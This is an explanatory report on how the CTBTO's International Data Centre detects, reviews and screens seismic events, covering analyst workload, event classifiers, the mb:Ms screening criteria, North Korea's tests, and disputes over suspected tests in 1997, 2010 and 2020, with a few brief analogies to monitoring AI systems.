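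One cause is a rule in the detection software that generally prevents it from recording two similar P-waves at the same station within 90 seconds. On most days, this avoids counting one wave twice. But the REB contains 743 events from the Tohoku area on 11 March, or about one every 90 seconds after the main earthquake, so many real aftershocks arrived too soon after the previous one to be recorded separately under this rule. The signals that the software did detect could be combined in so many ways that it produced a large number of false events. Some events that analysts eventually located off Japan were first listed in SEL3 as being in other parts of the world.

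It is harder to tell whether analysts also make more mistakes during a surge. The IDC's automatic spot-check tool, which compares signals with those of known events, confirmed 93% of the REB events on 11 March and about 98% a few days later, when there were fewer events. But on the first day of the Papua New Guinea sequence, it confirmed only 103 of 122 events, or 84%, although 122 is not an unusual load. The lingering vibrations from the main earthquake hide weaker signals from both the tool and the analysts, and may explain more of the difference than overwork.

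Cross-correlation, which finds signals that resemble those of earlier events, could reduce the analysts' workload. Slinkard (2015), in *Waveform Correlation Effectiveness During High Analyst Workload Sequences*, proposed using it for the regions and periods that had taken the most analyst time. In Kitov and Saragiotis's test on the Tohoku sequence, it found between 74% and 93% of each day's REB events. The best results came from the fourth day onwards, when the software could use reviewed aftershocks from the first days as templates. This timing assumes that analysts finish reviewing those days' events within 48 hours, which would be hardest at the start of a large sequence. However, templates made from the best events in the automatic list worked almost as well, and those events need no prior review.

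The resulting list was also about twice as long as the REB. On 14 March, when the REB had 444 events in the area, the list would have had nearly 900 entries. At a 93% success rate, analysts would have had only about 30 missing events to find, but about 475 extra entries to check. Kitov and Saragiotis expect less work overall than with SEL3, but note that the saving still needs to be measured.

### Why a lower threshold multiplies the work

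The Gutenberg-Richter relation describes how much more common small earthquakes are than large ones:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or above, a depends on the region and period, and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, lowering the threshold by one unit gives ten times as many events, and lowering it by half a unit gives about three times as many.

The second team that reviewed three days of data in September 2024 listed 63 events of magnitude 4.0 or above, an average of 21 a day. The table shows how many events the relation predicts at lower thresholds. It also includes the steeper slope of 1.33 that Graham and Le Bras measured in the REB.

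| Smallest magnitude | Predicted per day, b = 1 | Predicted per day, b = 1.33 | Listed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 3.5 | 66 | 97 | 56 |
| 3.0 | 210 | 449 | at most 79 |

The 79 events include all those with a body-wave magnitude, whatever their size, so the team listed well under half of the events that probably occurred at magnitude 3.0 or above. If a future network could detect them all, reviewing even the lower prediction of 210 events a day would take 105 hours at half an hour each, compared with 72 hours for the present first pass, which includes the false events.

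The event definition criteria prevent this by requiring arrivals at three primary stations. Most very small earthquakes are detected at fewer, so they don't qualify for the REB, however many occur. But each new station lets more small events qualify, so the workload can grow without any change to the rules. Graham and Le Bras estimate that the REB is now complete down to about magnitude 3.9, and that this threshold has fallen over twenty years.

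The criteria also limit what the IDC publishes more than they limit its analysts' workload. From 2000 to 2020, analysts saved 818,394 events in the LEB, but only 666,465 of them entered the REB, the official bulletin. The other 152,000, about 20 a day, still took up analysts' time.

Stricter criteria would reduce the work further but make the monitoring less sensitive. A small explosion that only two primary stations record stays out of the REB even if both signals are clear. Setting the alarm threshold for monitoring an AI system involves a similar trade-off, because a lower threshold can catch smaller problems but takes more of the reviewers' time.

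### Letting software reject events first

A more selective way to reduce the load is to remove events that are probably false before analysts see them. The 2026 classifier by Cohen and colleagues could do this. It rejected 59% of the false events on SEL1 once it took silent stations into account.

The method first uses the LEB to learn how likely each primary seismic station is to detect an event of a given size, depth and location. It then calculates how well a proposed event fits the data:

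fit = sum of log(p) for stations that detected it + sum of log(1 − p) for working stations that did not + fit of the measured times and signal strengths

Here p is the station's chance of detecting the event. As in NET-VISA's score, a silent station counts most against the event when the station was likely to detect it. The classifier averages each part of the sum separately over the relevant stations. It then uses logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, to combine these averages with the event's depth, its magnitude and the numbers of stations. An analyst can therefore see whether an event scored badly because a nearby station was silent or because the signals had the wrong strength.

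A less transparent version uses a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It also uses data on which stations detected the event. Cohen and colleagues set both versions to keep 95% of valid events and tested them on 61,658 events from November 2022 to November 2023, a year they had left out of the training data.

The next table shows how this would affect the analysts if 41.63% of the test events were valid, as in the whole ten-year dataset. That share gives about 25,670 valid events and 35,990 false ones.

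| | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| False events rejected | 21,300 (59%) | 25,800 (72%) |
| Valid events dropped | 1,280 (5%) | 1,280 (5%) |
| Events left to review | 39,070 | 34,570 |
| Reduction in the list | 37% | 44% |
| Share of the remaining events that are valid | 62% | 71% |

The random forest would cut the list from about 169 events a day to 95, but three or four of the events it dropped each day would be valid. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. When the IDC tuned NET-VISA, it counted one miss as equal to ten false alarms. The random forest rejects about 20 false events for every valid one it drops, so on average it rejects about twice as many as that weighting requires.

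But the average hides how quickly the returns diminish. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, in *Identifying Misformed Events Using Classification Techniques and Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores*, a conference poster on a similar classifier, give results for four settings. Applied to the same 61,658 events, they work out as follows:

| Valid events dropped | False events rejected | Reduction in the list | Extra false events rejected per extra valid event dropped |
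|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (260) | 45% (16,200) | 27% | 63 |
| 2.5% (640) | 59% (21,200) | 35% | 13 |
| 5% (1,280) | 72% (25,900) | 44% | 7 |
| 10% (2,570) | 82% (29,500) | 52% | 3 |

Raising the setting from 2.5% to 5% rejects only seven more false events for each additional valid one it drops. The IDC weights a missed event as heavily as ten false alarms, so the increase would do more harm than good, and the best setting would be somewhere near 2.5%. If a miss counted as 50 false alarms, even 2.5% would be too high.

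Analysts would probably save less work than these tables suggest, because they review SEL3, which seems to contain a smaller share of false events than SEL1. Rejecting a false event may also take less time than correcting a real one, so shortening the list by 37% could reduce the work by less than 37%. Analysts would also still have to search for events missing from the list.

The valid events that the classifier drops are also likely to be the ones that most need an analyst. Cohen and colleagues found that these events' scores rose markedly after review. In many cases, a station that seemed to have missed the event had recorded it, but the software had not included its signal. Adding the signal turned evidence against the event into evidence for it. If a filter removed such events automatically, the analyst could not find the mistake unless a later list or a search brought the event back.

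For this reason, the scores may be more useful for deciding what to review first. *Improved Automatic Seismic Bulletins Via Likelihood-Based Model Fit Scores for Classification*, a companion paper by the same team, suggests using the classifier to support analysts, who could start with the high-scoring events and treat a low score as a reason to look for missing signals. During an aftershock surge, the lowest-scoring events could wait. This would save less time than deleting them, but a wrong score would delay a real event rather than remove it.

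Cohen and colleagues left an event's location out of the final decision rule, even though it might help predict whether the event is valid. If the software rejected events more readily in certain places, a state could learn which places these were and carry out a secret test there. The classifier uses location only to work out which stations should have detected the event and what they should have measured.

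The random forest may weaken this protection. It doesn't receive an event's location, but the list of stations that detected the event roughly indicates where it happened. The program could therefore learn to rate events from a particular region as less likely to be valid. Comparing the share of valid events that each version drops in each region would show whether this happens.

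## How are natural events screened out without losing an explosion?

The REB now lists about 95 events a day. As soon as it comes out, a program screens out the events that don't look like explosions, based on their depth, how their two magnitudes compare, and the sound they made in the sea. About a third of the events are screened out this way.

### Why the program never declares an explosion

The program starts with the hypothesis that an event has the characteristics of an explosion and rejects it only if the measurements strongly contradict it. *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms* (Anderson, Patton and colleagues, 2011) describes this as an ordinary hypothesis test. If the hypothesis isn't rejected, the event may be an explosion or an earthquake that resembles one, and the member states decide which.

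Clearing a nuclear test would be a far worse mistake than leaving an earthquake on the list. Anderson and colleagues mention loss of life through military provocation among the possible consequences. The IDC therefore leaves many earthquakes uncleared to keep the chance of clearing an explosion very small.

Cleared events stay on record. The program first produces the Standard Event Bulletin (SEB), which lists every REB event with its scores and category. It then produces the Standard Screened Event Bulletin (SSEB), which leaves out the cleared events. Anyone who doubts a decision to clear an event can still find it in the REB and the SEB.

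### Depth

The deepest nuclear tests so far suggest a practical limit of about 3 kilometres, according to *Constraining shallow seismic event depth via synthetic modeling for Expert Technical Analysis*. The screening rule uses 10 kilometres and adds a margin for error. Fisk, Conrad and Jepsen, in *Development of Improved Capabilities for Depth Determination*, give the rule as experts recommended it in 1999:

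estimated depth − 2 × standard error − k > 10 km

The extra margin, k, is 20 kilometres if the depth comes only from the ordinary location calculation, and zero if analysts have found good depth phases (reflections from the surface, such as pP). For these to count as good, at least three stations must have recorded the same kind of reflection, and its delay must grow with distance from the event, as theory predicts.

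Suppose the standard error is 5 kilometres. Without depth phases, an event at an estimated depth of 45 kilometres is screened out, because 45 − 10 − 20 = 15 kilometres. An event at 35 kilometres stays on the list, because the same calculation gives only 5 kilometres. With good depth phases, even an event at 25 kilometres is screened out.

In the second half of 1999, this rule screened out 20% of the 5,412 REB events above magnitude 3.5. Only 2% met the conditions for depth phases. When Fisk and colleagues compared the ordinary depth estimates with the US earthquake bulletin, they found no event screened out by the rule that the US bulletin placed shallower than 10 kilometres.

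The depth phases were less reliable. In several cases, analysts had mislabelled other signals as these reflections, and the events still met all the conditions for being screened out. The automatic filter can therefore wrongly screen out an event because of an analyst's mistake.

The caution also has a drawback near test sites. Seven events near China's Lop Nor site had shallow depths based on reflections, but none met the condition on how the delay grows. A more sensitive method of detecting matching signals across an array's sensors provided evidence of genuine reflections for five of them.

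### Body waves and surface waves

The next criterion relies on the fact that explosions have a low Ms for their mb. This is partly because an earthquake's source is larger and slower. Sianipar, Diansari and colleagues (2015) point out in *Discrimination of DPRK February 12th, 2013 Earthquake as Nuclear Test* that a fault takes seconds or even minutes to break, while an explosion takes milliseconds. The program screens out an event if its Ms is high enough for its mb, after allowing for errors in both.

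Deep earthquakes also produce weak surface waves, so the mb:Ms criterion can't separate them from explosions, and the depth criterion has to. Selby (2015) writes in *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* that the physical basis of the mb:Ms comparison is still not fully understood, and that North Korea's first three tests had higher Ms values than other explosions of similar mb.

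The Ms measurement depends heavily on software. *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin* (Condon, Keeble and Selby, 2022) reports that the IDC assigns surface waves to REB events automatically. The software sometimes assigns waves from a distant event to a closer one. If it assigned an earthquake's surface waves to an explosion, the explosion's Ms would rise and the program might screen it out as a natural event.

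### Sound in the sea

An explosion in deep water is extremely loud and creates a gas bubble that expands and contracts, producing a repeated pulse of sound called the bubble pulse. An earthquake under the seabed produces no such pulse. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, put the interval between pulses at 0.7 seconds for a one-kiloton explosion at a depth of 1,000 metres. *The Hydroacoustic Component of an International Monitoring System* reports that the bubble pulse and the mix of frequencies separated explosions from earthquakes with high confidence.

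This criterion works only for an event that was definitely at sea, because an explosion under land could make little sound in the water. The IDC therefore records whether an event's error ellipse lies wholly offshore, wholly onshore or across the coast.

A missing bubble pulse is weak evidence on its own that an event was natural. An explosion just above the surface doesn't produce one, and shallow water can distort the sound. After US Navy explosions off Florida, the pulse was clear in seismic recordings but less clear at the hydrophones near Ascension Island.

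### Four outcomes

Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, describe how the program combines the criteria. It first removes events below magnitude 3.5 from consideration. It then scores the others on each criterion that has enough data. A score above zero means the event doesn't look like an explosion, and one such score is enough to clear the event, whatever the other scores are.

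The shares below are the usual ones since 2012. The last column applies them to 95 events a day, the average for 2024.

| Outcome | Condition | Share | Events a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not considered | mb below 3.5 | 35% | 33 |
| Insufficient data | mb of at least 3.5, but no score | 19% | 18 |
| Screened out | At least one score above zero | 32% | 30 |
| Not screened out | At least one score, but none above zero | 14% | 13 |

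About two thirds of the reviewed events, or 65 a day, therefore remain in the screened bulletin. Most remain because the program never tested them. Only about 13 a day went through at least one test without being cleared.

The filter works best on large events. It screens out about 95% of those above magnitude 6, but only about 45% of those between 3.5 and 4, where another 38% have insufficient data. It screens out none below 3.5. A secret test of around 0.1 kilotons would probably fall close to magnitude 3.5.

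The IDC's website for member states also displays a zero when the program couldn't calculate a score, so users can't tell whether an event failed to pass a criterion or was never tested against it.

### The score that nobody uses

Another criterion in the original design compared the strength of P-waves and S-waves at nearby stations. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (Fisk, Bottone and colleagues, 2000) tested all the criteria on more than 30,000 events from 1996 and 1997 and on 93 older nuclear explosions in Nevada and Kazakhstan.

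The IDC still calculates and stores this P/S score, but the program does not use it. The member states' Working Group B decided at its 49th session that using the score would increase the chance of screening out an explosion.

The program can use a score only to clear events. If one score clears an event, another that points towards an explosion can't keep it on the list of uncleared events, so adding a criterion can only make the list shorter. This applies even to the P/S ratio, which clearly showed that North Korea's 2006 test was an explosion.

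Suppose each criterion has a 2.5% chance of wrongly clearing an explosion, and the errors are independent. With three criteria, the chance that at least one does so is 7.3%. With four, it is 9.6%:

1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 0.096

An AI monitor that closed an alert whenever any one of several checks found it harmless would have the same weakness.

In *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, Anderson and Selby (2012) showed Working Group B two ways to control the total error rate when several screening criteria are used. One is to make each criterion stricter as more are added. With four criteria, each would need an error rate of about 0.6% to keep the total at 2.5%.

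The other, Fisher's method, combines the evidence from all the criteria. Suppose only 1% of explosions would appear as deep as an event, but half would have at least as high an Ms for their mb. A rule that needs only one result below 2.5% would screen out the event. Fisher's method gives a combined value of about 3%, which is above 2.5%, so the event would stay on the list. The drawback is that some deep earthquakes would also stay, because their weak surface waves count as evidence for an explosion.

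### North Korea's six tests

Stations widely recorded all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017 (Peacock, Bowers and Selby, 2018, *Maximum-likelihood magnitudes for DPRK announced underground nuclear tests*). These tests are the only nuclear explosions that the present system has had to deal with, apart from an alleged test in 2010 that remains in dispute.

*North Korea*, Pearce's article for the CTBTO's magazine, describes how the IDC handled that country's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006. The test appeared in SEL1, the first automatic list, with signals from more than ten primary stations. The error ellipse for its location covered nearly 2,500 square kilometres. After analysts reviewed the event and added more stations, the ellipse covered less than 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows for an inspection.

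The REB for that day came out late on 11 October, within the planned two-day deadline. The secretariat had sped it up because member states were so interested, so this is weak evidence that analysts could meet the deadline every day. The screened bulletin followed two hours later and listed the test as "not screened out", along with nine other events that day.

Pearce concludes that the system worked as intended, with fewer than 60% of the planned stations contributing. That is fair for detection and location. The filter kept the test on the list but did not distinguish it from the other nine events. Analysts could tell it apart only by its location in North Korea and the government's announcement.

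The automatic processing made errors even on these well-recorded tests. The Matsushiro array in Japan, about 950 kilometres away, was the only primary array within 1,000 kilometres whose data the IDC was using in both 2006 and 2009. NORSAR's *Seismic Monitoring of the North Korea Nuclear Test Site* (2010) reports that the array recorded strong signals both times, but the software got the wave's label or direction wrong. As a result, the array contributed nothing to either automatic location, though analysts could still use its arrival times.

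NORSAR also measured how small a repeat test this one array could detect by cross-correlation, with the 2006 signal as the template. The researchers added a scaled-down copy of a test signal to the noise every 20 minutes in nearly three and a half years of recordings. The method detected 95% of the copies of the 2009 test down to about magnitude 3.0, and half of them at about 2.6. At the same threshold, the original recordings produced only seven detections, two of which were the real tests. This performance was possible only because the researchers already had a template from the same site.

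### How close the 2009 test came to being cleared

North Korea's second test, on 25 May 2009, was easy to detect. Analysts located it from 72 arrivals at 59 stations, and the REB gave it an mb of 4.5 and an Ms of 3.6. The danger came afterwards, when the program compared the two magnitudes. Koch, in *Re-Examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, gives the line that it used at the time:

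Ms = 1.25 × mb − 2.2

The program screened out an event if its Ms was above the line by more than the margin for error. At an mb of 4.5, the line is at an Ms of 3.425, so the test was about 0.18 above it, on the earthquake side. It was not screened out only because that difference was within the margin. The 2006 test had also come close to the line.

Koch then checked the 15 Ms measurements behind the average. Six were 0.2 to 0.5 above it and seven were about as far below. Almost all the high values came from stations to the west and northwest, across the Eurasian continent. One of the low values came from a station where the surface wave didn't stand out from the noise. Seven more IMS stations had usable surface waves that the REB had left out, and nearly all of them gave high values. Including them raised the average Ms to 3.74.

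*Analysis of Reviewed Event Bulletin reported surface wave magnitudes* (Koch, 2010) concludes that the program would most likely have screened out the test with these additional data, which means that more complete measurements would have led to a worse decision.

### The revised line

The two tests led the IDC to reconsider the rule. Selby, Marshall and Bowers, in *mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited*, proposed a new line, for which they examined the magnitudes of 409 past explosions. Sianipar and colleagues give it as:

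Ms = mb − 0.64

The table compares the Ms an event needs to reach each line, before any margin for error.

| mb | Old line | Revised line |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.80 | 3.36 |
| 4.5 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| 5.0 | 4.05 | 4.36 |
| 6.0 | 5.30 | 5.36 |

The 2009 test, at 3.6, is 0.26 below the revised line, on the explosion side. It is still below the line with Koch's higher value of 3.74, and barely below it with the 3.84 he obtained from German stations. Sianipar and colleagues find that the 2006 and 2013 tests also count as explosions under the revised line. The change matters most for small events, because the old and revised lines almost meet at magnitude 6.

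Averaging more stations can't correct an error they share, and moving the line doesn't solve that problem. If the rock under North Korea makes surface waves unusually strong, for example, every station will tend to record a high Ms. Adding stations will make the average look more precise, but it will still be too high. Anderson and colleagues therefore separate the noise at each station from "model error", which affects the whole event.

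Anderson and Selby use this test, where n is the number of stations:

Z = (Ms − mb + 1.4) / √(0.15 + 0.1/n)

In the model, an explosion's surface-wave magnitude (Ms) is on average 1.4 below its body-wave magnitude (mb), and Z measures how far an event departs from this. The 0.1 represents station noise, which shrinks when averaged over more stations, and the 0.15 represents model error, which does not.

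The calculation for the 2009 test uses 27 stations, an Ms of 3.687 and an mb of 4.62, which give a Z of about 1.2. About 12% of explosions would score at least as high, so the program should not screen out the test as a natural event. With the same measurements but without the 0.15 allowance for model error, Z is about 7.7, which would make an explosion seem practically impossible.

With many stations and a 2.5% risk of wrongly clearing an explosion, this test would clear events whose surface-wave magnitude (Ms) is more than about mb − 0.64, where mb is the body-wave magnitude. This threshold is the same as the revised line, so that line already includes a sensible allowance for model error.

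The published sources don't include the exact date of the IDC's rule change, but in 2010 Koch was already describing the old line as the one applied "at the time". Villagrán and colleagues' yearly figures fit a change around then. The share of REB events that were "not screened out" rose from 3.9% in 2009 to 10.0% in 2010 and 14.0% in 2012, and has stayed near that level. Villagrán and colleagues don't give a cause, and the network was also growing. But a higher line would raise the share, because many small earthquakes that the old line screened out would no longer be.

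### Does anyone use the filter?

Villagrán and colleagues report that 117 users subscribe to the REB by email, 31 to the SEB and 15 to the SSEB. They suggest that this may reflect less interest in the two screening products. The IDC's training courses for national data centres don't cover the screening categories, although Villagrán and colleagues consider screening very important for verification.

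Subscriptions are an imperfect measure of use, because a national centre may get the bulletins from the IDC's website and one subscription can serve a whole team. The SEB is arguably more useful than the SSEB, because it includes the scores for every event and lets a country set its own limits. But even if no subscriber takes both, only 46 receive any screening product by email, well under half the number who receive the REB.

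Governments have good reasons to skip the screened bulletin. A government that worries about one test site can pick out the events near it without a worldwide filter. One that wants to monitor the whole world would still have about 65 events a day to consider after screening, and the events screened out are mostly deep or large earthquakes that its own seismologists could dismiss quickly. The filter saves little work because it screens events out cautiously, to avoid losing an explosion.

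## What happened when governments and experts disputed an event?

A government that makes its own selection of events near a test site also has to decide what they were. Three small events have led to public disputes over whether they were nuclear tests: one under the Kara Sea, off northern Russia, in 1997, one in North Korea in 2010, and one near China's test site at Lop Nor in 2020. The largest had a magnitude of about 3.5, the minimum that the CTBTO's filter considers today.

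### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a magnitude 3.5 event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. The test-ban treaty had opened for signature less than a year earlier. CIA analysts first told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, and American officials asked Moscow whether it had broken its pledge not to test.

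The Washington Times made the suspicion public on 28 August (Nilsen, 1997). According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997), Russia's atomic energy minister replied the same day that the event was an ordinary earthquake in the Kara Sea, 60 miles from Novaya Zemlya. Moscow also demanded an apology.

Seismologists could check the minister's claim by working out how far the event was from their stations. At this range, the delay between P-waves and S-waves grows by roughly nine seconds for every 100 kilometres. The delay at a station in northern Finland was longer than it had been for past Russian tests, which put the event at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. A station on Svalbard helped narrow the location to the seabed more than 100 kilometres southeast of the site. At frequencies above 4 hertz, the ratio of P-waves to S-waves also matched earthquakes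 in the region and differed clearly from past explosions.

Neither station belonged to the IMS. ARCESS, the IMS array in northern Norway best placed for this comparison, supplied no data for the event. *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), a commentary in Nature, explains that more distant stations may record a small event well, but not at the high frequencies needed to tell an explosion from an earthquake. Without data from the open scientific stations, the experts would have had a much weaker case.

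A classified US Air Force study soon reached the same conclusion. It located the event about 130 kilometres southeast of the test site and found that it was most likely a small earthquake. The Federation of American Scientists describes a strong consensus among specialists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada that the event was an earthquake.

The US government withdrew its suspicion on 4 November, 80 days after the event. By then the CIA's director had asked a panel of outside experts to study the data. According to the CIA statement, the panel found that the event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the test site and not nuclear, although seismic data alone could not show for certain whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. The panel was therefore more cautious than most seismologists. It probably also drew on other evidence. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear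 Test Accusation*, a Washington Post article from before the verdict, mentions that there were no sounds of an underwater blast and no signs of drilling or unusual activity at sea.

Coincidence seems to have strongly influenced the CIA's first conclusion. The panel agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at Novaya Zemlya in mid-August, so analysts who knew about them had reason to expect a signal from that direction. Earthquakes are also rare there, and seismologists had previously confirmed only one near the islands, a magnitude 4.3 in 1986. Both facts made a test seem more likely, but neither was evidence of where this event had happened.

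Once officials had confronted Moscow, it became harder for them to change their assessment. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) notes that the government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, even though the event's location was strong evidence for an earthquake. Some officials and scientists told the Washington Post that the delay was partly due to distrust of Russia's activities near the test site and partly due to the CIA and senior policymakers' reluctance to admit a mistake. Harold Smith, a senior Pentagon official, was already telling reporters that he personally thought it was an earthquake. The Nature commentary concluded that the technical systems had passed "with flying colours" but that the American agencies could have done better.

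### North Korea, May 2010

The second dispute was over radioactivity detected in April and May 2010. IMS radionuclide stations and similar national facilities recorded several detections at level 5, the highest category, according to *The Case of the 12 May 2010 Event in North Korea*. In 2012, Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish radionuclide specialist, argued that they came from two small North Korean nuclear tests, one in mid-April and one around 11 May. He acknowledged there was no seismic evidence, but cited an estimate that stations outside the country could miss an explosion of up to about 50 tons.

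Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, thought this limit was far too high for the days in question. An estimate of what a network can detect in future has to assume ordinary conditions and the network's own stations. But seismologists studying a past date can use the most sensitive station that was running, even if it isn't part of a monitoring network.

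They searched recordings from a station at Mudanjiang in northeastern China, around 250 to 370 kilometres from possible sources in North Korea. For 14–16 April and 10–11 May, they used cross-correlation to look for signals with the same shape as those from the 2006 and 2009 tests. The correlation between the two tests had reached 0.20. On the five suspect days, the correlation with either test never exceeded 0.07, and the highest values for the two tests came at different times, as one would expect from noise. They concluded that no well-coupled explosion above about one ton had occurred near the test site on those days. In a well-coupled explosion, the explosive is in close contact with the rock, with no cavity to muffle it.

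The search covered the period up to midnight UTC on 11 May. Three years later, Zhang and Wen reported seismic evidence of an explosion about nine minutes after that period ended. Extending the search at Mudanjiang would not have helped, because that station has no usable data for the event, but the case shows how much a negative result depends on what people decided to check.

Zhang and Wen had used Chinese stations about 80 to 200 kilometres from the test site. Other researchers could not get that data, so they looked elsewhere and found recordings from two temporary sets of instruments that happened to be running in China. The recordings confirmed that something had shaken the ground at that time. Its magnitude was below 2, much too small for the IMS to monitor.

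An explosion was still only one possible cause. Kim, Richards and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, located the event about 4 to 10 kilometres southwest of the 2009 test and measured its P/S ratios at different frequencies. They combined such measurements in a linear discriminant function, which in its general form is a weighted sum:

score = c + w₁ × log(P/S)₁ + w₂ × log(P/S)₂ + …

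The researchers choose the constant and the weights so that known explosions score on one side of a dividing line and known earthquakes on the other. At nearby stations, the 2006 and 2009 tests scored as explosions. The 12 May 2010 event scored as an earthquake at frequencies between 6 and 12 hertz.

This is the best evidence on what the event was, but it has some weaknesses. Kim and colleagues developed the function with recordings from Mudanjiang and then had to apply it to other stations. It gave correct results for the 2006 and 2009 tests, which suggests that this worked. But those tests, with magnitudes of 4.1 and 4.5, produced ground motion more than 100 times as large as the 2010 event. Nobody had a recording of a known nuclear explosion at the site as small as the 2010 event for comparison. Kim's team also included all three people who had rejected De Geer's claim in 2012, so a repeat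 of the analysis by another team would be useful.

The earthquake does not explain the radioactivity. Schaff and colleagues did not examine De Geer's radionuclide data, and noted more generally that specialists were still learning to interpret the many signals from much-improved xenon detectors. It is therefore still unclear what the stations detected in 2010, although the seismic evidence gives little support to a nuclear test. Resolving the question requires judgment about how to weigh seismic evidence against radionuclide evidence, and few people are expert in both.

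The argument took place mostly in scientific journals. The seismologists first found nothing, then accepted that there had been an event, and then concluded that it looked like an earthquake. They could revise their conclusions without having to retract an accusation against a government.

### Lop Nor, June 2020: one station and an old suspicion

At 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, PS23, an IMS primary station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, recorded two very weak events 12 seconds apart. They were in the region of Lop Nor in western China, where China tested nuclear weapons until 1996. One station is too few for an event to enter the REB, and the REB lists nothing at 09:18. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the REB's only event in the region that day came 80 minutes later, with a magnitude of 3.87.

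The United States was already suspicious of Lop Nor. In August 2019, the State Department wrote that China had probably carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but it did not conclude that China had violated the treaty. In April 2020, two months before the event, the department called activities at Lop Nor throughout 2019 a cause for concern (Tate, 2020). China rejected the allegations the next day.

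On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, directly accused China at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva of having conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for tests in the hundreds of tons. Michigan Public (2026) also quotes his claim that China used "decoupling" to hide its activities. Decoupling means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock.

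On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the alleged Chinese nuclear test and put its magnitude at 2.75. He said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to Brumfiel (2026), *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He also said that the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

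### Two statements from Vienna

The table compares the CTBTO's statements of 6 February (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*) and 17 February (CTBTO, 2026).

| | 6 February | 17 February |
|---|---|---|
| What the IMS recorded on 22 June 2020 | No event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" | "Two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" |
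| What the IMS can do from about 500 tonnes upwards | Detect nuclear test explosions | Identify events consistent with nuclear test explosions |
| Conclusion | More detailed analyses "have not altered that determination" | Not possible to assess the cause with confidence from these data alone |

A reader of only the 6 February statement would probably have concluded that there was nothing to explain. Eleven days later, the CTBTO had two events of unknown cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change puzzling. The paper notes that the CTBTO and the United States gave details on the same day and suggests that they may have been in contact.

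A simpler possibility is that the CTBTO had since learned the exact time to check, which makes a weak signal at one station much easier to find. DiNanno had given only a date, while Yeaw gave the minute, and the CTBTO's second statement begins with "the specific time of 9:18am UTC". But this may not be the whole explanation, because the statement of 6 February had already mentioned more detailed analyses.

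The two statements are compatible if "consistent with" in the first means "strong enough for us to identify as a possible explosion". But in ordinary English, an event whose cause is unknown may be consistent with an explosion. The CTBTO would have avoided the confusion if it had said from the start that it could not rule out an explosion below its threshold. Companies that monitor AI systems face the same choice of wording when they report finding no incidents.

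### What 500 tonnes means

The IMS can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, but it can record much smaller events. Reports of the dispute often fail to distinguish between identifying an event and recording it. For example, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) quotes the statement of 17 February with the word "detecting", where the CTBTO's own page has "identifying".

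Robert Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February that the network registers extremely small events but cannot determine the origin of all of them, "at least not with today's technology" (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). In April he told reporters that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to Rudaw.

The signals from Lop Nor were far below that level. A well-coupled explosion of 500 tonnes in hard rock would have a magnitude of a little over 4 and produce at least 20 times as much ground motion as an event of magnitude 2.75. Many stations would normally record an explosion of that size.

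A single worldwide figure also leaves out large local differences. Liang cites a Lawrence Livermore laboratory report that templates from past tests may let the IMS detect new explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. This figure, too, is for detection. A match would show that the signal resembles an earlier explosion, which is stronger evidence than its size alone, but analysts would need a suitable recording of the old test. The 500-tonne figure also doesn't apply to an explosion in a cavity. If the cavity reduces the signal twentyfold, a 500-tonne explosion will look like one of 25 tonnes.

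### Explosion or earthquake?

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, also found the signal. Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told Brumfiel that the ratio of the different waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from only one station. He would not rule out a natural event. In a statement of 19 February, which Liang quotes, NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place".

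A single station can be misleading because an earthquake sends out strong P-waves in some directions and strong S-waves in others. A station where the P-waves are strong and the S-waves are weak will record something like an explosion. Seismologists can usually see whether the pattern changes with direction when they have several stations around the event, but they can't tell from Makanchi alone.

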